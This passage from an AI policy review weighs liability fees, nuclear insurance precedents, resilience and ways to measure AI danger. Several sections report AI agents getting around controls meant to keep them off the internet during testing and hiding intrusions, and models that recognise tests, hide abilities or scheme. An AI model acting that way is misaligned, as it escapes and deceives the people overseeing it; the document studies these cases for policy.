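Only governments can raise much more money than this. Trout points out that they already insure AI developers for free, because no government could credibly promise to leave the victims of a huge disaster without help. He would make developers pay for that protection through a compulsory fee on each large training run.

In the worked example, the fee would be $100 million. A small developer could pay this far more easily than a $10 billion bill that had a one-in-100 chance of coming due, and the government would not have to wait for a small accident before charging it. The fee therefore avoids both main problems with Weil's repair.

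To set the fee, the government would regularly survey experts, including the developers themselves, on the chance of various disasters. Developers would have a reason to understate the risk, so Trout would leave out each developer's answers when calculating its own fee. Trout would also pay all respondents under a scheme called the Bayesian Truth Serum, which rewards answers that are more common than respondents predicted. If 30% of experts put a risk above 1%, but respondents had expected only 15% to do so, that answer would earn a bonus. In theory, people then do best by answering honestly, as long as they expect most others to do the same.

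The scheme can encourage experts to be honest, but if their honest estimates are wrong by a factor of ten, the fee will be too. The government would also need to estimate the size of the loss, perhaps from scenarios. Liability was attractive because nobody in government had to predict the danger. Trout's fee gives up that advantage and closely resembles the tax on AI risk that Weil thought officials could not calculate.

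Trout would spend the money on safety research, with more public funding for projects that several developers support. This is a good use of the money because liability gives companies little reason to share such work. But he acknowledges that a government could not compensate for extinction either.

### What nuclear power shows

Nuclear power is the main precedent for insuring a technology whose worst accidents no company could pay for. In the 1950s, American power companies were reluctant to build reactors without a limit on their liability. Congress set one in the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which also guaranteed some compensation for victims.

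Compensation for a nuclear accident now comes in layers, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025). Each plant has $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, every operator in the country pays up to about $158 million for each of its reactors, however safely it runs them. This pool is a version of Friedman's shared liability. Operators pay at most $24.7 million per reactor a year, so the pool could take more than six years to pay out in full. If the damage exceeds the insurance and the pool combined, Congress decides whether to provide more.

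The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Nuclear Operators’ Third Party Liability Amounts and Financial Security Limits* (2026) lists a US total of $15.35 billion for 94 reactors, with a possible surcharge of up to $742.7 million. Other countries require much less.

| Country | Limit on a power plant operator's liability | Insurance or other security required |
|---|---|---|
| United States | $15.35bn, plus surcharge | $500m per site, then the shared pool |
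| United Kingdom | Rising in stages to €1.2bn | Same as the limit |
| France | €700m | €700m |
| China (2011 figure) | 300m yuan | 300m yuan |
| Germany | None | €2.5bn |
| Japan | None | ¥120bn |

Germany and Japan hold nuclear operators liable without limit, but an operator can't pay more than it has. Japan requires operators to hold financial security of less than $1 billion. The damage from the 2011 Fukushima disaster has exceeded $90 billion, and the Japanese government had to step in. For a US accident involving three reactors, as at Fukushima, the Congressional Research Service calculates a liability limit of $47.8 billion, which is far more than the security Japan requires but still well short of the damage from Fukushima.

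The American nuclear insurance system has worked well for smaller accidents. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, insurers quickly gave evacuated families money for living expenses. They eventually paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs, according to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*. No American accident has yet gone beyond the first layer of insurance.

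There is less evidence that the shared pool made operators safer. Congress created it in 1975, but *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* reports that the operators formed no mutual insurer or effective self-regulatory body until after Three Mile Island. The threat of paying for another operator's accident apparently did not prompt them to act until one had happened. AI developers compete much more fiercely than power companies, so Friedman's scheme might also fail to change their behaviour until after an accident.

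The premiums cover only a small part of the risk. A site with one reactor paid about $1.1 million on average in 2025 for its $500 million of cover. Nobody pays a premium for damage beyond the pool, even though a cap on liability "does not limit the actual risk of harm", as Kierans and colleagues put it. Weil rejects Price-Anderson as a model for AI because the public bears the largest losses.

A nuclear-style pool would also work differently with so few companies. To raise the $14.85 billion that American reactors would contribute, five AI developers would owe about $3 billion each. The largest of them could plausibly pay that, and the money would help victims of a moderate disaster. But an American power company also needs a licence to run a reactor, however much insurance it has. Because the nuclear precedent combines a price with a strict limit, it is poor evidence that a price alone would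 be enough.

### Harm that crosses borders

All of these designs assume that victims can hold the responsible company liable. Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, argues that AI harm often crosses borders while liability law stays national. In her example, a company in Southeast Asia builds a medical chatbot on an American open model. If the chatbot gives dangerous advice, a local court can hold the local company liable, but that company may have little money to pay victims. It is unclear whether the court can also hold the American developer liable.

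Nuclear treaties make a plant's operator responsible for all the damage and send claims to the courts of one country. This is easier for a power station, which has one operator and a fixed location, than for a model that many companies adapt and resell. Tran thinks finding the right company to hold responsible may be nearly impossible in practice. Holding the original developer liable would at least direct claims to a company with money, but it would make that company pay for damage caused by other companies' changes.

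Even the nuclear system has large gaps. Its two main treaties, the Paris and Vienna conventions, operated separately until the late 1980s, so victims in a country under one had no automatic claim for an accident in a country under the other. China still belongs to neither. The international fund that tops up compensation in much of Western Europe holds only €300 million.

Tran also considers the schemes that compensated people for injuries from Covid-19 vaccines. These schemes paid without requiring proof of fault, even in countries with weak courts. But governments had good reason to support vaccines that protected everyone. If governments paid for AI accidents in the same way, the public would cover the losses while companies kept the profits.

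She expects an effective system to need several layers, including strict liability and international funds, but proposes no specific institution because rivalry between the United States and China makes agreement difficult. Weil suggests a treaty under which each country would enforce the other's court judgments, but doubts it is feasible. Without one, a Chinese victim of an American model, or an American victim of a Chinese one, may have nobody to sue, which would leave the developer with little financial reason to avoid harming them.

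### How far a price can replace a limit

Putting a price on risk could do much to control it when the potential losses are no more than perhaps $20 billion. A rich developer or its insurer could compensate the victims, and small accidents would show whether the price was roughly right. Strict liability with compulsory insurance would be a sensible rule for losses of this size, whatever legislators decided about larger risks.

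For larger losses, only a fee charged in advance could make developers face the full cost, and its size would depend on how the loss is valued, which is contested. For a training run with a 0.01% chance of causing human extinction, the fee would be $60 billion at Posner's minimum value and $8 trillion if each life counts for $10 million. A few developers might manage to pay the first fee, but nobody could pay the second, so it would amount to a ban. Officials who chose between these figures would in effect be deciding whether to allow the training run.

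Charging developers for risk also works only if they respond to money. Trout doubts that the heads of OpenAI and xAI would act very differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash in case of an accident. He thinks industry leaders see the race to build advanced AI as a contest over the fate of humanity. A leader who believes that will accept a very high price to avoid losing. Investors and insurers may not, which is a good reason to involve them, but their refusal to risk their own money can't stop a developer that finds the money elsewhere.

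Finally, payment justifies imposing some risks less well than others. A company that damages a factory can pay to rebuild it, and the owner may be no worse off. If an AI system kills everyone, the fee its developer paid beforehand compensates nobody. The government has to decide how much of that risk to permit, rather than allow any amount a developer is willing to pay for.

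## The case for waiting for evidence and building resilience

A government that decides how much risk of extinction to permit needs some idea of how large the risk is. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think nobody knows this even roughly. They want governments to stop basing policy on made-up numbers and to collect better evidence. In the meantime, they want governments to strengthen whatever a faulty or misused AI system might damage.

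### Three places a probability could come from

*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, a July 2024 essay in the AI as Normal Technology newsletter, covers the ways a forecaster could justify an estimate to a skeptic.

One way to estimate a probability is to count past cases. An insurer can estimate a driver's chance of a crash from the records of similar drivers. The estimate might change by 20% depending on which drivers the insurer picks, but that is accurate enough to set a premium. Extinction caused by AI has no similar cases. People have tried using the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed large numbers of people, but none of these is evidence about whether someone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

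A good theory can make up for a lack of past cases. Astronomers have recorded thousands of small asteroid impacts and can extrapolate from them to the frequency of large ones. Data from nuclear tests help them work out how big an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin harvests worldwide. This works because asteroid impacts are purely physical. The danger from AI depends on future inventions and on how companies and governments respond to them, and nobody has a reliable model of either.

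That leaves expert judgement. In late 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a months-long tournament in which AI experts and forecasters with a record of accuracy estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 and tried to persuade each other.

| | 25th percentile | Median | 75th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
| Expert forecasters | Close to zero | 0.38% | 1% |

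Few participants changed their minds. The participants' written reasons were mostly speculation about what AI might do, such as persuading the operators of critical systems to hand over control. Narayanan and Kapoor see no special knowledge behind these reasons.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that track records are almost no help in deciding which forecaster to trust about very rare events. Suppose one forecaster always gives the true probability, and a second does the same but never goes below 1%, even for a one-in-a-million risk. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that, under a common scoring rule, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure that the first would score higher.

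That number depends heavily on the set-up. The two forecasters answer different questions, and only one question in a hundred is about an event rare enough to tell them apart. If both answered the same questions, all about events with true probabilities below 1%, about 1,000 questions would be enough. So it is possible to catch a forecaster who exaggerates the probability of rare events. But nobody knows whether skill at predicting other rare events carries over to AI, which is the harder problem.

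Narayanan and Kapoor also give reasons to expect estimates of AI risk to be too high. People who think AI could change the world are more likely to study it, and some scoring rules impose an infinite penalty on a forecaster who calls an event impossible if it then happens. They set aside reasons the estimates might be too low, because they think the burden of proof lies with people who want to restrict what others do.

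### What unreliable estimates can't show

One reader commented on the essay that uncertainty weakens the arguments on both sides. AI as Normal Technology claims that restricting AI development is likely to increase the risk of extinction, which is also a forecast with no past cases or accepted theory to support it. A regulator who rejected all the estimates would have no more reason to think AI was safe than to think it was dangerous.

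The estimates also differ within a range that matters for policy. In Jones's baseline model, spending money on AI safety is worthwhile once the initial risk exceeds about a third of 1%. The expert forecasters' median is just above that threshold and the AI experts' median is about nine times the threshold, although both groups forecast over a much longer period than Jones used.

Narayanan and Kapoor's stronger argument, about political legitimacy, is that a state should not limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. If a government forbids a company to publish its model's weights, it should give the company a better justification than a survey of experts' guesses. This is a good reason to demand more evidence for a ban than for a reporting rule. But a developer also imposes a risk on people who never agreed to it and can reasonably object,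 so the principle doesn't always favour the developer.

They advise choosing policies that would help, or at least do no harm, whatever the true risk is. The reader accepted this but asked that the policies also work well if the risk turns out to be high.

### AI as a normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to be comparable to electricity or the internet, which transformed society over decades while people stayed in charge.

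"AI as Normal Technology" separates the invention of AI methods from the products companies build with them and from the slow process of people changing how they work. Factory owners saw little benefit from electricity for nearly 40 years after Edison's first power station, because they had to redesign their factories around it. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for at most 3.5% of working hours. Adoption is even slower where mistakes are dangerous. Epic, a health-records software company, built a tool for predicting sepsis that seemed accurate in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals.

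On this view, most harm also arises when people use a model, and that is where they can best prevent it. Suppose a criminal asks a model to write a persuasive email to a company's employee. The model can't determine whether the email is for marketing or for stealing a password, because it has no access to the criminal's plan. A model that refused all such requests would be useless to honest customers. Email filters, secure browsers and staff training protect against the fraud whether a person or a model wrote the message.

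Narayanan and Kapoor apply the same reasoning to AI that pursues the wrong goals. They argue that a system has to behave well in many small jobs before anyone gives it an important one. If a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible tried to steal them, its owner would switch it off and redesign it. They call catastrophic misalignment "speculative", meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research could help settle whether it is.

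The argument from slow adoption is more reassuring about jobs than about attacks. Kapoor and Narayanan concede in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, May 2026) that an attacker can cause harm without waiting for organisations to change. Their argument about misuse therefore depends on whether new capabilities help attackers or defenders more.

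### What they changed after the summer of 2026

Two months later, AI agents caused harm before anyone had deployed them. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the July break-in mainly to a research model that only OpenAI could use. During testing, the agents got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet.

In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (September 2026), Kapoor and Narayanan admitted to three mistakes. They had paid too little attention to dangers that arise while companies develop and test models, and they had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions. They had also underestimated how uneven AI's abilities are, so they were surprised by how quickly AI improved at hacking.

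They now say that preventing such incidents is urgent and that AI companies should be liable for what their agents do. They also want more investment in control, which means restricting and monitoring agents so that they do little damage even if their goals are wrong. They expect extra money to achieve more on control than on alignment research, since known control methods would have prevented the Hugging Face attack. They even describe standards for how companies organise their safety work as a way to pace the frontier, a phrase they borrow from Amodei.

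These are substantial concessions. If harm can begin inside a laboratory, defences around customers aren't enough, and someone has to check what happens inside. On this point, their position has moved towards that of people who want outside evaluators within the companies.

They think their prediction that dangerous behaviour would appear gradually and visibly also held up. The agents were far from causing serious harm and bad at hiding what they had done, and the public reaction was fierce. But people hear only about the agents that get caught, which weakens this evidence. Matias and Zhang (2026) point out in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* that after the OpenAI case, developers found similar incidents at other firms that nobody had previously discovered or disclosed.

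Their framework also has a stated exception. In a July talk, *What will be left for us to work on?* (AI as Normal Technology, 2026), Narayanan said the framework would hold unless there was a sudden break with past trends, for example because AI began improving itself. Narayanan and Kapoor's *At a glance* lists an August essay arguing that AI agents couldn't yet do open-ended AI research. In November, Anthropic announced that it had met its own threshold for automated research, partly because of what it expected from future models. That doesn't prove that a break has happened, but it makes one much harder to treat as a remote possibility.

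### Defences that any attacker has to pass

Resilience is a system's capacity to keep working through a shock. A government builds it before harm occurs, as it would write an ex ante rule, but doesn't have to know where the shock will come from.

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) breaks the path to harm into five steps: someone develops an AI capability, it spreads, someone uses it harmfully, the use succeeds, and this leads to wider damage. Capability thresholds and licences act on the first two steps. Adaptation takes as given which capabilities exist and who has them, and acts on the last three.

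| | Aim | Attack on a power grid | Theft of secrets by email |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid | Fewer harmful attempts | Agreements to bring attackers abroad to justice | Make staff contact details harder to find |
| Defend | Fewer attempts succeed | AI-assisted defence, shared warnings | Train staff, limit who can open sensitive files |
| Remedy | Less damage from each success | Backup systems, rapid repair, compensation | Leave false documents among the real ones |

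The benefits of resilience measures multiply. Suppose, for illustration, that criminals make 100 attacks a year, 10% succeed, and each success costs $50 million. The annual loss is $500 million. Measures that halve the number of attacks, the success rate and the cost of each success would cut the loss to an eighth, or $62.5 million. If AI then made attacks ten times as common, the loss would be $625 million instead of $5 billion. The measures would provide this protection even if nobody had predicted when attacks would increase or which company's model the attackers would use.

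The calculation is too favorable to the defenders in one respect, because better AI may also make each attack more likely to succeed. If it doubled the attacks' success rate, that would cancel the defenders' entire gain from the middle step.

Adaptation can also reduce harm from models that no regulator can reach. Bernardi and colleagues cite an estimate that training GPT-3 in 2020 cost at least $4.6 million in computing. Two years later, another company claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. By 2024, 29 organisations had trained models with more compute than GPT-3. In June 2026, according to Matias and Zhang, University of Toronto researchers showed that publicly available models could power a computer worm that changes its strategy as it spreads. Fixing the flaws that such a worm exploits would help against it, even though licensing frontier developers would not.

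The main obstacle to making a biological weapon is physical, because an attacker needs materials, equipment and practical skill as well as instructions. Kapoor and Narayanan therefore want better screening of synthetic biology orders, so that a company would notice if it were asked to make a dangerous stretch of DNA. They would also track dangerous materials and pay trusted experts to look for gaps in the system. These measures would also help against terrorists who don't use AI.

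Yet compulsory screening is itself a rule made before any harm occurs, and it falls on companies that aren't the attackers. Those are two of the three features that the Knight First Amendment Institute essay uses to identify an "extraordinary" intervention. The third is that it bypasses the normal process of government. Resilience still involves precautionary regulation, but it moves some of that regulation from AI companies to DNA suppliers, hospitals and power companies, where the restriction may well be smaller and the benefit more certain.

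### How well patching is holding up

Computer security is the sceptics' best precedent. Early internet worms did billions of dollars of damage, and teenagers brought down major websites. In response, companies paid outsiders to report flaws, improved browsers and operating systems, and got better at sending out software fixes. Governments didn't respond by restricting access to computers. Automated tools have long found flaws on a scale no human could match. These tools were free to everyone, but defenders made better use of them because they had deeper access to their own systems.

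The Hugging Face attack provided some evidence that restrictions can hurt defenders. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* reports that Hugging Face couldn't use OpenAI's or Anthropic's best models to defend itself and turned to Chinese ones. The Trump administration had made the American companies limit their models' cybersecurity abilities as a condition of release. Regulators could avoid this harm by giving trusted defenders fuller access, as Anthropic already does when it exempts some users from its biology filters.

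By November 2026, however, patching was under severe strain. In *Why Everything Is Suddenly Breaking All at Once*, Thompson (2026) described failures at Microsoft, the FAA, United Airlines, several large banks and the National Security Agency, all within two weeks. The FAA halted every flight in the country on November 13. Thompson blamed growing numbers of AI-assisted attackers, neglected old systems, and companies that rushed out software fixes that broke things.

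In a thread that Menon reposted, the cybersecurity expert Nicole Perlroth said that most of the outages seemed to come from bad updates. She also said that people were finding three times as many serious flaws as a year earlier, that attackers were exploiting them an average of seven days before a fix was available, and that firms that help victims recover had a six-month backlog. These are one expert's figures, but they describe a real difficulty, because testing a fix for longer gives attackers more time to use the flaw, while a rushed fix may itself do damage.

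The case for resilience still stands, and backup systems look more valuable after such a month. But the month also shows that a defence can work for decades and then fall behind within a year. Defences also take a long time to build, particularly in the schools, hospitals and small government agencies that Kapoor and Narayanan regard as most exposed. They acknowledge that the American government's record on resilience is underwhelming. The government would have to pass laws, find money and coordinate many agencies, and it isn't good at any of these.

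Waiting for evidence and building resilience lead to different policies here. Kapoor and Narayanan argue that restrictions can't keep a capability scarce for long because open models are at most a few months behind the best closed ones. But a few months are useful to someone repairing a hospital's network. They accept that testing models before release could give defenders time to prepare, so a short delay can be part of a resilience policy.

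### What early rules cost

Sceptics object to adding strict AI rules to all these defences in case they are needed, because rules written too early are often wrong and may outlast their purpose. Truth on the Market's *AI Risk and the Very Large Hammer* (2026) asks whether a proposed fix targets the point where the risk arises or just applies to anything labelled "AI". The FRONTIER Act's tiers, which depend on how much a company spends, do badly on that test.

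The most common complaint is that laws use the wrong definitions. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay cites laws that label whole fields, such as insurance or hiring, as high-risk. An insurer might use AI to decide a claim or only to read the text on a scanned form, and those two tasks may differ more than insurance differs from another industry. Laws that distinguish only between automated and human decisions have a similar fault. If a system with careful human oversight has to meet the same requirements as one with none, companies have less reason to pay for oversight.

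Frazier (2026), in *How to Handle “The Adolescence of Technology” Like Adults*, criticises proposals in Utah and Washington that would make AI companion services remind users, sometimes every hour, that they are talking to AI. Nobody knows whether these reminders work, and people may learn to ignore the warnings that matter. Many state laws also don't require anyone to collect the data that would show whether they work, and they lack sunset clauses, which make a law expire unless legislators renew it.

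Fixed costs hurt small companies most. If complying with a law costs $1 million a year, that is 20% of revenue for a company that earns $5 million and 0.2% for one that earns $500 million. The frontier laws in California and New York exempt smaller companies from their main duties for this reason. Frazier says start-ups dispute whether such exemptions spare them, but gives no figures. The fixed-cost argument is convincing against broad rules for all AI products but much weaker against rules for a handful of frontier developers.

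Past mistakes have been hard but not impossible to undo. The American government once restricted exports of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation into a programmer who had released some. Courts and later administrations rolled the restrictions back, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping. The surveillance powers that grew after terrorists began using dynamite lasted longer.

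*Radical Optionality* describes the libertarian case for "permissionless innovation", in which governments do little beyond enforcing existing laws and helping industry write voluntary standards. Its supporters say calls to prevent speculative AI risks resemble those that led to excessive regulation of nuclear energy. *AI Regulation is Unsafe* adds that politicians tend to protect small, well-organised groups at everyone else's expense, a problem known as regulatory capture. Its claim that no government would seriously consider regulating misaligned AI was out of date by 2026, when California's law already covered models that evade their developers' control. If politicians are as short-sighted as the paper suggests, they will also neglect backup systems and pandemic defences.

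Sunset clauses would address much of the complaint about repeal, but a divided legislature might let a useful rule lapse. Waiting is also risky, because by the time the right definitions are clear, the industry may be too entrenched to accept them, a problem known as the Collingridge dilemma.

### When one failure is enough

Resilience makes attacks rarer, less successful and less damaging, but it accepts that some will succeed. A defence that stops 99% of attempts still has a 63% chance of letting at least one through if it faces 100 independent attempts. That would be an excellent result for phishing, because a company can recover from a single stolen password, but a terrible one for an engineered virus capable of killing a large part of humanity. To reduce the chance of any success in 100 attempts to 1%, the defence would have to stop 99.99% of attempts.

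The remedy step also stops working as the harm grows. Backup generators limit the damage from an attack on the grid, but nothing can remedy extinction. To prevent extinction, society has to rely on the other two steps or on keeping the capability out of the wrong hands.

Kapoor and Narayanan would say that this assumes a system or an attacker able to cause extinction, which nobody has shown to be possible, and that relying on restrictions is brittle because one stolen model or cheaper training method could defeat them. Both points are fair. The second is a good reason never to rely on restrictions alone, but not a reason to drop them for the most dangerous capabilities. When a single failure is fatal, a second barrier that is only 90% reliable would prevent nine-tenths of the failures that the first one misses, as long as the two fail independently.

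### Where sceptics and supporters of strict rules agree

The Knight First Amendment Institute essay sorts resilience policies into four groups. Three should help whatever AI turns out to be: protecting institutions such as the free press, building expertise in government, and taking practical measures such as early-warning systems and legal protection for whistleblowers. The fourth includes open models and more competition between developers. The essay acknowledges that these might make a superintelligent system harder to control. Most of the remaining dispute is about this group and licensing.

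Incident reporting has the widest support. Thallam (2026), in *With Mythos, a Fable as Old as Time*, blames the 2026 break-ins on faulty test environments that years-old security standards could have prevented, and denies that the models outsmarted anyone. Thallam still suggests that Congress could require companies to report incidents. Matias and Zhang are more worried, and want independent reporting to cover open models and agents as well as frontier developers. The state laws and the FRONTIER Act already contain reporting duties for the largest companies, so the open question is how far to extend those duties.

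*Radical Optionality* and Narayanan and Kapoor also partly agree about preparing for more than one future. *Radical Optionality* starts from the same uncertainty that Narayanan and Kapoor describe, but warns that delay has its own risks. LawAI argues for keeping options open partly because it sees a real possibility that AI as transformative as the industrial revolution will arrive within ten years. Narayanan and Kapoor expect slower change, but they too want policymakers to be ready to change course if that expectation is wrong.

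That readiness needs a trigger, just as a capability threshold does. One possible trigger comes from Kapoor and Narayanan's prediction that dangerous behaviour will become visible early. If investigators found that an AI system had broken into outside computers and hidden the intrusion for months, that prediction would have failed, and much of the case for waiting would no longer hold.

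## Can danger be measured before it does harm?

A trigger that depends on investigators discovering a hidden break-in works only after some harm has begun. To act earlier, a government or company needs an observable measure that rises with the danger. People have proposed four candidates: the compute used to train a model, its test results, expert judgement, and estimates of the losses from a hypothetical disaster.

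### Training compute

Developers can calculate training compute fairly easily. A common rule of thumb is to multiply the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) by the number of tokens (short pieces of text) in its training data, then by six. Meta's Llama 3.1-405B has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15 trillion tokens, which gives 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP. Epoch AI puts the figure at 3.8 × 10^25.

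This measure's main advantage is that it is available early. Developers have to set aside computing power before a large training run, so under the EU's AI Act they are expected to know in advance that a model will cross the threshold, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. An inspector with access to the developer's records can check the figure, which the model cannot influence.

Outsiders without that access have to estimate. By mid-2025, Epoch AI had identified 33 publicly disclosed models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, and 22 more that might have been. It considered its estimate precise for only nine of the 33. For many of the others, it inferred compute from benchmark scores. Regulators want to do the reverse and use compute to predict capability. When Epoch tested its method on models whose compute it knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. The method put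 Qwen-2.5 72B, a Chinese model, at 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, above the EU's threshold, but the true figure was 7.9 × 10^24, below it.

Later counts are hard to compare. CSIS, using Epoch AI's data in May 2026, found only about 18 models above 10^25 FLOP, although a model's training compute can't fall after its release. CSIS most likely left out the less certain estimates. It also placed GPT-4.5 above California's threshold of 10^26 FLOP, whereas Epoch AI's earlier list had it below, at 6.4 × 10^25.

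The number of models matters because a regulator who can examine ten thoroughly can't do the same for 200. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected a median of 10 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by 2026, about 30 by the start of 2027 and over 200 by 2030. Its scenarios for 2027 ranged from about 10 to 80. CSIS found three in May 2026. Developers may have trained fewer huge models than expected, or stopped publishing enough for anyone to count them. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecast that between 103 and 306 models would exceed the EU's lower threshold by the end of 2028.

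Even an exact compute figure would become a worse guide to danger over time, because developers keep finding ways to get more capability from less compute. Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn, in *Beyond FLOPs*, give the example of Griffin, a Google DeepMind design that performed about as well as standard models after training on less than a sixth as many tokens. By the rule of thumb, a saving that large would cut the training compute for a model of the same size from 3 × 10^25 FLOP to 5 × 10^24, half the EU's threshold. Distillation can produce a similar drop. Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn also warn that some developers may stop training just below the threshold to avoid regulation.

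Extra computing at the time of use weakens the link further. A developer can let the same model work on a problem for a minute or a week without changing its training compute. In early 2025, when companies were reportedly disappointed with their largest training runs, Caputo warned in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) that a shift toward computing at the time of use would undermine laws built around the scale of training. Progress since then has confirmed much of that concern. A law could also count computing at the time of use, but customers decide much of that after the model's release.

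Some dangers do not require much compute. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2022 report on MegaSyn, a drug-discovery model that produced a range of toxic compounds, including the nerve agent VX. American rules on investment in Chinese AI account for specialised models by setting a threshold of 10^24 FLOP, instead of 10^25, for systems trained mainly on biological sequences. The lower threshold would not apply to a chemistry model like MegaSyn.

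The EU has been arguing about its own threshold since 2025. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that France and Germany wanted to raise it to reduce the burden on local companies. Experts including Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision. The European Commission can change the figure without new legislation, and must do so when technical progress makes it necessary. In February 2026, an internal note listed a review among the year's priorities, according to *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026). But in April, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that the Commission had not committed to a change, although observers expected tens of models to pass the threshold in the coming months.

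Raising the threshold to 10^26 would leave only Grok-3 and Claude Opus 4 on the list, out of the 25 models for which Epoch AI gave a number in 2025. But it would still miss dangerous models below the threshold, and there would probably be more of them. In *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, Maldonado proposes that CAISI write a definition based on dangerous capabilities and update it regularly. That would target the danger more directly, if someone can measure those capabilities.

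### Capability tests

Tests measure something closer to what regulators care about, because they show what a model can do and not just how much work went into it. But a model may fail a test and still have the ability, particularly if the testers skip standard methods for eliciting it, as Anthropic once did.

Testers can also only look for dangers they have thought of. Carpenter and colleagues point out that the prompts, the test environments and the list of hazards come from the testers' imagination. Customers will later use the model in ways nobody tried.

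A test may also accurately measure the wrong thing. In a RAND exercise published in 2024, which Carpenter and colleagues discuss, researchers played the part of violent groups planning a biological attack. Access to a language model made little difference to how workable their plans were. This was useful evidence about planning with the models of the time, but it couldn't show whether anyone could have carried out the plans, or whether the same teams would later have found better uses for the model. A similar gap between written answers and laboratory work produced Anthropic's "zone of ambiguity".

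Unlike a medicine in a trial, an AI model can recognise that it is being tested, and may then behave better than it otherwise would or hide an ability. Carpenter and colleagues cite research by Meinke and others showing that frontier models can scheme, meaning that they pursue aims they conceal from people. Anthropic has acknowledged that its models may recognise more tests than the company realises. Monitoring a model's written reasoning can expose some of this behaviour, but it has become less reliable as models have improved.

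A test could lose much of its value if dangerous models recognise it and hide what they can do. In an invented example, one new model in ten is dangerous, and a test catches 80% of the dangerous models and wrongly flags 5% of the harmless ones. A model that passes then has a 2.3% chance of being dangerous, down from 10% before the test. If half of the dangerous models recognise the test and hide what they can do, the test catches only 40% of all the dangerous models, and a model that passes has a 6.6% chance of being dangerous. The real numbers may well be getting worse, because models probably get better at recognising tests as they gain the skills that the tests look for.

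Testing can do harm too, as the Hugging Face break-in showed. The more realistic a test is, the harder it is to contain.

### Asking 272 experts

Experts can take account of evidence that no single test captures. In the largest recent attempt to collect their views on specific risks, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries. It used the Delphi method, in which people answer anonymously, read everyone else's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025, and 214 people completed them all.

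The survey covered 24 risks, and each expert estimated the severity only of those they knew about. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, to show how likely they thought each level was over the next five years. They did this once assuming no new AI safeguards and once assuming that companies and governments would make pragmatic, cost-effective efforts. The table gives the average probability of a catastrophe for the four risks that scored above 16% without new safeguards and for which both figures are available.

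| Risk | No new safeguards | Pragmatic safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities, whether through misuse or accident | 21.5% | 12% |
| People using AI for weapons or cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| Competition that leads to unsafe releases | 16.6% | 7% |

Without new safeguards, the average was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. With them, it stayed above 10% for five and was at least 5% for all 24.

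These figures are less extreme than they may seem, because a catastrophe could mean more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion of financial loss, or comparable damage to something like democracy. At $10 million a life, a million deaths come to $10 trillion, a hundred times the financial threshold. Hurricane Katrina, which cost $125 billion, would have met that threshold. The top level has no upper limit, so an expert who feared another Katrina and one who feared extinction could have given the same answer. The survey therefore provides little evidence of how likely the most extreme harms are.

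Saeri and colleagues acknowledge other weaknesses. Of the 826 people they invited directly or through colleagues, only 163 took part, and others volunteered through a public form. People who worry about AI were probably more likely to respond, and participants rated the areas they had chosen to specialise in. As few as 34 people rated some risks. The experts were not proven forecasters, who usually give lower probabilities for extreme events. The researchers did not define "pragmatic" precisely, so the experts may have had quite different policies in mind.

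The experts also disagreed most about how likely the catastrophic outcomes were, and a rule for extreme risks depends on that estimate more than any other. Narayanan and Kapoor object that nobody has past cases from which to estimate this likelihood, so more rounds of discussion may not resolve the disagreement.

Even with a perfect survey of this kind, a regulator couldn't decide whether one company's new model needs stronger safeguards than another's, because the survey only estimates the chance that AI in general will cause a certain type of harm. Such surveys are also slow. The last answers were seven months old when the study appeared in June 2026, a month before the Hugging Face attack. The survey is most useful for helping to decide which dangers deserve testing and funding.

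### Putting a price on imagined disasters

The category "Weapons and cyberattacks" covers everything from one criminal using a chatbot to a government using autonomous weapons, so two experts who give it different probabilities may not disagree about any specific event. Carpenter and colleagues would ask experts about one detailed event at a time.

They divide disasters into those that have happened, those that somebody has imagined, and those that nobody has thought of yet. Insurers mostly work from past events. The proposed method, which they call dark speculation, is meant to shrink the unimagined group, and goes through these steps:

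1. A team writes a detailed story of a disaster, including who does what, in what order, and where a different decision would have prevented it.
2. A separate group of insurance underwriters estimates how often such an event would happen and how much it would cost.
3. Meanwhile, the underwriters revise their estimates for disasters that have actually happened.
4. For each type of risk, the team multiplies the estimated frequency by the estimated cost. It adds up the results to get a total expected loss.
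5. The team publishes the story and the estimates, and starts on another story.

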